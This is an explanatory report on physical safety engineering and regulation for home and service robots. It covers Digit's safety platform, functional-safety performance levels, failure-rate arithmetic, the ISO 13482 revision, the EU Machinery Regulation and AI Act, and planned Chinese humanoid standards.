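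Digit has to detect people reliably before it can work without barriers. Agility plans to do this with Halos, a safety platform from NVIDIA that combines a computer for running neural networks with a separate safety processor. The safety processor has its own power supply, clock and connections, so a crash in the main computer shouldn't disable it.

NVIDIA hasn't explained how Digit's detector will work, but it has published a related design that watches a workplace through fixed cameras:

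1. Neural networks find and track people and vehicles in the images.
2. A monitor checks for blocked cameras, lost connections and images unlike the training data, such as those from a room where a light has failed.
3. Another program combines reports from several cameras, and discards any that are too old or too uncertain.
4. A fixed set of rules on the safety processor decides whether to stop the robot, change its speed or temporarily switch off some of its onboard protection.

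This design deals with several of the perception failures described earlier, including outdated measurements and unfamiliar scenes. Its fixed rules still depend on a neural network to find people, and the monitor in step 2 has to detect when that network is unreliable.

The last option in step 4 needs particular care. In NVIDIA's example, an autonomous forklift loads a trailer, and its own sensors repeatedly misclassify the walls and cargo as obstacles. When the cameras show nobody in the loading area, the system turns off the forklift's onboard protection so the forklift can work at full speed. It turns the protection back on when someone enters or the camera images deteriorate.

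NVIDIA says this gives better throughput and more reliable coverage than onboard sensors alone. However, it lets a learned detector lift a restriction. If the cameras miss a worker crouching behind a pallet, the forklift no longer has the onboard protection that might have caught the error. The certification company TÜV Rheinland has inspected the concept, which is useful evidence about the design but doesn't show how often it fails in use. Few homes will have several fixed cameras covering every room, so a home robot would have to rely mainly on its own sensors.

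NVIDIA runs an accredited laboratory that inspects products built on its platform, and Agility is using the laboratory to prepare Digit for certification. An outside agency then makes the final decision, which matters because NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the products it inspects.

### Vacuums and delivery robots

Older service robots rely on simpler reflexes. A typical robot vacuum has a bumper with switches behind it, downward-facing sensors that detect the edge of a stair, and switches that trip if a wheel drops. When any of these sensors or switches triggers, the robot backs away or stops, whatever its mapping software has planned. These reflexes are dependable because they use direct measurements and need no description of the room.

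They are also enough only because the robot is small and slow. A vacuum weighing 3.5 kilograms and moving at 0.3 metres per second has about 0.16 joules of kinetic energy. NEO at walking speed has about 29 joules, more than 180 times as much, so it can't safely detect a toddler by contact the way a vacuum detects a chair leg.

Robots that carry meals, parcels or hospital linen are heavy, and they usually detect obstacles before touching them. Many use a laser scanner with fixed zones, slowing down when something enters the outer zone and stopping when it enters the inner one. The system doesn't need to recognise the object, but a scanner that scans only one horizontal plane can miss a tabletop above it or a foot below it.

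A robot that stops safely can still cause trouble if it blocks a hospital doorway when a bed has to get through. Besides the number of collisions, an operator of such a fleet would therefore need to know how often robots got stuck, where, and how long it took someone to move them.

### Who or what was in control

The events described above differ greatly in how much an outsider can learn from them.

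| Event | Who reports it | What was in control | Is the cause known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit fell when communication failed | The maker | Digit's own system, after losing contact with its external safety controller | Mostly |
| A Figure robot hit a refrigerator | A former employee, in a lawsuit | Not stated in the summaries | No |
| A Figure robot nearly kicked someone | A former employee, in a lawsuit | Not stated in the summaries | No |
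| Figure's robot failed 183 home trials | The maker | A learned policy, with people able to intervene | Not from the success rate |
| ER 2 halted a humanoid near a person | The maker | A learned model that requested the stop | Yes, but this was a success in a test |

None of these accounts comes from an official investigation. The clearest concerns a fault that the maker has already fixed, and the most alarming come from someone in a legal dispute with the company. Both sources may be right, but they have reasons to be selective, so their accounts are a poor basis for comparing robots.

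### What the missing rates would show

Calculating an injury rate requires a count of injuries and a measure of exposure, such as the hours robots spend moving near people. Humanoids still have very little exposure. Nexithon Technologies reports that Agility had three robots at its flagship customer and earned $174,362 in the first half of 2026. Three robots each working eight hours a day for 250 days a year would accumulate 6,000 hours.

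If nobody was hurt in that time, a standard statistical rule puts the highest plausible injury rate, at 95% confidence, at about 3 divided by the number of hours, which here is one injury per 2,000 hours. A home robot that moved for two hours a day could injure someone every 1,000 days and still be consistent with that record. Digit also works behind barriers, so even a perfect record would be very weak evidence about the risk to someone standing beside it.

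Short trials have the same problem. If all 420 of Figure's home trials had passed without an injury, the rule would exclude only rates above about 0.7% per task. A robot doing ten tasks a day could still injure someone about every two weeks.

Intervention rates would provide evidence sooner than injury rates, because interventions happen far more often. But a low rate can mean either that the policy rarely does anything dangerous or that the safety layer rarely detects the danger. The arm that knocked over the undetected glass bowl, for example, recorded no interventions. A robot with better sensors could record more interventions than one with worse sensors and still be safer.

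Remote operators also make injury rates harder to interpret. If an operator takes over whenever a child enters the room, the learned policy never runs in its most dangerous situations. Removing the operator could then sharply raise the injury rate, even if the policy had caused no injuries before.

Without such data, nobody can say whether NEO's soft body makes it safer in practice than a heavier robot, whether Figure's learned balance controller causes more falls or hard impacts than a hand-written one, or whether any of these robots is safe enough to leave alone with a child. To answer those questions, makers would have to log every intervention, fall and unexpected contact, along with the preceding command, what the sensors detected, which component acted, and whether a person was controlling the robot remotely. They would also have to publish how many hours the robots operated near people,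 with autonomous and remote control counted separately.

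## What safety standards and law require

Safety standards require a robot's maker to work out, before the robot goes on sale, how it could hurt someone and to show that the parts meant to prevent this are reliable enough. This approach, which engineers call functional safety, doesn't rely on injury rates, which nobody has for home robots. Its basic unit is the safety function, a function whose failure would raise the risk of injury, such as stopping an arm that presses too hard on someone.

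ISO 13849, a standard for machine control systems, grades the reliability of safety functions from performance level a (lowest) to e (highest). ISO's 2024 draft standard for service robots adopts this method and the one in IEC 62061, a related standard.

### From a crushed hand to a required level

ISO 13849 provides a risk graph, a decision tree with three questions. Would the injury normally heal, or would it be permanent or fatal? Are people exposed to the hazard rarely and briefly, or often and for long periods? And could they usually get out of the way? The answers give the level that the safety function must reach:

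| Injury | Exposure | Person could avoid it | Person could hardly avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | Rare or brief | a | b |
| Slight | Frequent or long | b | c |
| Serious | Rare or brief | c | d |
| Serious | Frequent or long | d | e |

A home robot's arm may be strong enough to crush a hand against a worktop. The injury is serious because the hand may never fully recover, and exposure is frequent because people in a kitchen are often within the arm's reach. The force limit has to reach level d if the arm moves slowly enough for an adult to pull the hand away, or level e if the arm is fast or the hand belongs to a toddler.

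The standard lets engineers lower the required level by one if the hazardous event is unlikely, but it is hard to argue that it is unlikely when an unpredictable learned policy moves the arm. Using a weaker arm is a better way to lower the level. If its motors can cause nothing worse than bruises, the required level falls to b or c.

The answers depend partly on judgement. Two engineers who agree that an injury would be serious could still choose any performance level from c to e. The service-robot draft leaves less room for judgement, because a mandatory annex of about 17 pages sets performance requirements for safety functions.

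### What level d allows

At level d, a safety function may fail dangerously between once in ten million hours and once in a million hours. A dangerous failure is one that removes the protection, such as a relay that sticks and can no longer cut power to the motors. For 100,000 robots that each run three hours a day:

- The robots run for 100,000 × 3 × 365 = 109.5 million hours a year.
- At one failure in ten million hours, that gives about 11 failures a year.
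- At one failure in a million hours, it gives about 110.

A failure injures someone only if the robot needs the safety function before anyone notices the fault. Suppose each robot tests the function every day before it starts work. If the policy requires the function once every 30 hours, about 5 of the 110 failures would still be undetected when the function was needed. If it requires the function once an hour, about 75 would. A policy that requires the function less often therefore makes the robot safer, even though ISO 13849 does not count this benefit.

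### Why makers keep the policy outside the safety function

A maker could in principle make the learned policy itself responsible for not crushing hands. It would then have to show that the policy fails dangerously less than once in a million hours. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). For 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5% at the highest permitted rate, so

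T = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 / 0.000001 = 3 million hours

The test would require about 3 million hours of operation without a dangerous failure, which would take one robot 342 years or 1,000 robots 125 days of continuous running. A single dangerous failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. Each significant update changes the policy's behaviour, so the test would have to start again. A maker that updated its policy every month would need about 4,100 robots running day and night to complete the test between updates.

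A fleet of 100,000 home robots would accumulate three million hours in ten days, but the maker would be testing the policy on its customers, and the result would apply only to conditions like those in the test.

A simple stop circuit can reach level d by calculation instead. Suppose it has two channels, either of which can cut the motors' power, and each channel fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours. The robot tests both before every three-hour working day. Separate faults would disable both channels on the same day about once in three billion hours. A common-cause failure, such as one from overheating, is much more likely. If 2% of each channel's failures also disable the other, the circuit fails about once in five million hours, which is within level d.

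ISO 13849 prescribes how engineers must specify, review and test software rather than giving it a failure rate, because software doesn't wear out. This works for a short program because a person can check every branch. A network with billions of learned parameters has no branches that a person can review and no parts with known failure rates, so engineers can do little except test it.

The required level applies to the whole chain from sensor to motor, and the failure rates along the chain add up. If a sensor fails dangerously 0.3 times in a million hours, a safety PLC 0.01 times and the power cut-off 0.2 times, the total is 0.51, so the chain reaches level d. If a neural network replaces the sensor and misses one in every thousand people who approach, then at two approaches an hour it fails 2,000 times in a million hours, and no improvement to the PLC could offset those failures.

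These calculations explain why robots usually use a learned policy for housework and separate, simple components for safety functions. This separation is harder to achieve in a humanoid, which needs its balance controller to stop safely, so the controller becomes part of the safety function. If that controller is a learned network, as in Figure's Helix 02, its maker faces the three-million-hour problem again.

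### Which standard covers which robot

| Standard | Robots covered | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482:2014 | Personal care robots, including mobile household servants | Published |
| ISO 13482, second edition | Service robots for homes and businesses | Final draft in approval, June 2026 |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots | Published |
| ISO 25785-1 | Balancing robots at industrial sites | Committee draft, June 2026 |
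| ISO 25874 | Requirements common to service and industrial robots | Working draft, April 2026 |
| UL 3300 | Consumer and commercial service robots, mainly in North America | Published |

ISO 13482 is the main international standard for home robots with arms. Its second edition drops robots that carry people and adds clauses on cybersecurity and on using lifts. The draft of that edition excludes toys, medical robots, cleaning robots and lawn mowers, most of which have their own standards. A robot with several uses is covered if any of them is within the scope, so a humanoid that vacuums and folds laundry is covered despite the exclusion for cleaning robots.

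The draft's scope is "limited primarily to human safety", so it would do little to protect objects, such as a glass bowl at the edge of a table. It also warns that an older standard's figures for how fast people approach machines may not suit children and elderly people. A maker who reuses a separation distance set for a factory therefore still has to check that it suits the people in a home.

The revision began in November 2021, according to *Robotics*, the project page of the German standards body DIN. ISO registered the final draft for formal approval in July 2025 and still listed it as in the approval phase in June 2026. The new edition may have come out since then, because the testing company Intertek advertises a webinar on "EN ISO 13482:2026" in its *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*.

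ISO 10218 applies to industry and does not cover the hazards of a robot that moves around, according to ISO's proposal for a standard on balancing robots. The resulting draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers machines that need active control to stay upright and could become unstable without power. It applies only to workplaces where public access is prohibited or restricted, and refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482 for other settings.

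No dedicated standard covers balance for humanoids in the home. The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 has about five pages on robots that tip over while standing, moving, carrying loads or colliding. Its clause on the control system that keeps a robot stable takes up less than a page, which seems short for a robot that falls over if its controller fails.

ISO's draft of common requirements, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, is at an earlier stage. It excludes robots that ISO 10218 or ISO 13482 already covers, so it may change little for a typical home robot.

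UL 3300 covers robots for service, communication, information, education and entertainment, and Intertek lists it among North American requirements. Such standards are generally voluntary unless a law, a retailer or an insurer requires them. The United States does not generally require consumer products to be approved before sale, so testing to UL 3300 may be the only outside check a home robot gets there.

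### Learning inside a safety function

Long before VLAs existed, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the functional safety standard from which many others derive, recommended against using AI to correct faults at safety integrity levels 2 to 4. Level 2 roughly matches performance level d.

ISO and IEC published a more detailed treatment in 2024, the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469. It sorts uses of AI by their relation to the safety function:

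- **Level A:** AI is part of the safety function, like a neural network that detects people and triggers a stop.
- **Level B:** AI only helps engineers develop the safety function.
- **Level C:** AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for instance by making the robot need it more often.
- **Level D:** AI is outside the safety function, and enough separation keeps it from having any effect.

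If an independent limit caps the force a household robot can apply, the robot's learned policy belongs in level C or D, depending on how well the policy is separated from the limit. A latent safety filter, which learns from images which actions lead to a spill, would belong in level A if the maker relied on it to protect people.

The report also sorts the technology into three classes. Existing standards are enough for the first, the second needs additional methods to show that it has the required properties, and no known set of methods is enough for the third. A small decision tree that an engineer can read may fit the first class, but a deep network that finds people in camera images doesn't. The report offers only guidance, and ISO and IEC have been preparing a specification, TS 22440, to set requirements.

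### Europe's Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. Manufacturers must first remove hazards through design, then add protective measures, and only then warn users about the remaining risks, an order that favours light, soft robots over heavy ones with warning labels.

Several of its requirements bear directly on the conflicts between a policy and its safety layer:

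- A machine with self-evolving behaviour must not act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- Neither the machine nor its operator may change its settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.
- The machine must not drop what it is holding, including when the power or the network connection fails.
- An emergency stop must act as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and may trigger protective movements. This leaves room for a robot that tilts a pan of hot oil upright before it stops.
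- Losing a connection must not lead to a hazardous situation. The early version of Digit that fell when communication failed would have struggled to meet this rule.

Machines with self-evolving behaviour must also be able to record how their software-based safety systems reach decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. These records would contain much of the information missing from public accounts of robot accidents. But their only purpose is to show an authority, on request, that the machine complies, so the public may never see them.

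The regulation's treatment of learned components depends on whether they perform a safety function:

| Design | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Learned policy does the tasks, fixed components built into the robot keep it safe | The maker |
| Separately sold person detector or safety controller, without self-evolving behaviour | The maker, if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements; otherwise an outside body |
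| Separately sold safety component with self-evolving behaviour | An outside body |
| Self-evolving safety system built into the robot | An outside body, for that system only |

Harmonised standards are European standards that give makers a recognised way to meet the law. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* confirms that outside assessment of self-evolving safety components is compulsory. The law therefore gives makers a second reason, besides the testing problem, to keep learning out of safety functions. It does not require outside assessment of a learned policy that has no safety function, such as one that only decides where to pour tea.

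The regulation's definitions don't include "self-evolving behaviour". IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* gives the example of an algorithm that continuously updates. A broader reading also covers a network that stopped learning before sale, because its behaviour came from training. Makers of home robots usually freeze a network before they release it, so if only continuously updating algorithms count, most learned person detectors would escape compulsory outside assessment.

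In September 2025, industry associations asked for more time in *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions*. They warned that companies and authorities might interpret the rules differently, and wanted outside assessment of AI systems to start at least 24 months after the Commission had settled the matter in its guide. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed any delay. The EU amended the regulation in July 2026 but kept the January date and the assessment rules.

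The regulation may not cover a home robot. It excludes household appliances for domestic use if EU law on low-voltage or radio equipment covers them, but it doesn't define "household appliance." A robot vacuum easily fits the description, while a humanoid that cooks and helps someone out of a chair is much harder to classify. Radio-equipment law generally lets makers assess physical safety themselves, so a humanoid that counted as an appliance might avoid compulsory outside assessment even if a learned detector triggered its protective stop.

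### Overlap with the EU's AI Act

The AI Act also regulates AI in safety components, so a learned person detector in a machine could have come under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, stops most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems from applying directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

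EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, says in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the change aims to reorganise the obligations without removing them, and that its effect depends on what the Commission writes. The digital rights group EDRi objects in *AI Omnibus deal* that the change pushes AI in machines away from the AI Act's general rules and towards sector-specific ones.

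From January 2027 until the new requirements apply, makers must follow the Machinery Regulation's provisions on learning systems. They may use standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply. The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents, which could produce some of the accident data that nobody collects now.

Those rules may not apply to a household robot's learned policy. The amended AI Act defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. According to its explanatory text, AI meant only for automation or convenience doesn't fulfil a safety function. A robot that pours tea is automating a chore, but a mistake could scald someone, so lawyers could argue either way. A safety component must also meet other conditions to count as high-risk.

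### Mandatory standards in China

China is moving towards mandatory standards for humanoid robots. In August 2026 its industry ministry proposed formulating at least 100 key standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). On 2 December the ministry announced plans for nine mandatory standards, including ones for mechanical safety, electrical safety and ethics, with comments open from 3 to 9 December.

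According to Xinhua, the ethics standard would require a user's active confirmation before intimate physical contact. A robot could meet that requirement with a fixed rule like the feeding mode described earlier, which only a person can switch on, not the policy. The standard would also restrict emotional attachment to robots and require each robot to have an identification code that nobody can alter. These standards are still only planned, and their technical limits have yet to be set.

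### Wrong decisions by a robot that works as built

Critics object that functional safety deals mainly with broken parts and faulty logic. A robot that brings someone the wrong pills has no fault that a second channel or a self-test could detect.

Suppose, to use invented but modest numbers, that each of the 100,000 robots does ten tasks a day and makes one harmful decision in 10,000 tasks. Together they would make 36,500 harmful decisions a year, over 300 times the 110 failures that level d allows. Force limits would make many of those decisions harmless, but they wouldn't help with the pills.

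The standards address autonomous decisions, but the section on them in the 2024 draft of ISO 13482 fills only about one page of more than 120. The Machinery Regulation requires makers to reduce all relevant risks, including those from bad decisions. But there is no equivalent of the performance level for these decisions, with an agreed measure of how often a robot may decide wrongly and a method for showing that it meets the limit.

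ISO 21448 is a standard for road vehicles that covers hazards arising without any fault. Engineers using it look for situations in which a working system would still behave dangerously, such as when a camera faces a low sun, and then reduce the risk from both known and unknown situations. Much of this could carry over to home robots, but the list of situations would be far longer, because a car mostly has to avoid collisions while a household robot also has to do tasks such as giving each person the right pills.

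### Committees and product cycles

Standards also take much longer to write than policies take to train. The revision of ISO 13482 was still awaiting approval more than four and a half years after it began, while Google replaced its robot planning model after about three months. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that research also lags in adapting key safety standards to new technology. Most of the studies dealt with physical safety, and fewer with standards.

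The delay in standards matters less when the safety function is independent of the policy. A force limit that reaches performance level d protects a hand in the same way whichever policy moves the arm, so a standard from 2014 can still be useful for a robot from 2026. The delay matters more for new kinds of robot, such as the two-legged robots that makers are preparing to put into homes. The only ISO standard being written specifically for balancing robots does not cover those used in homes.
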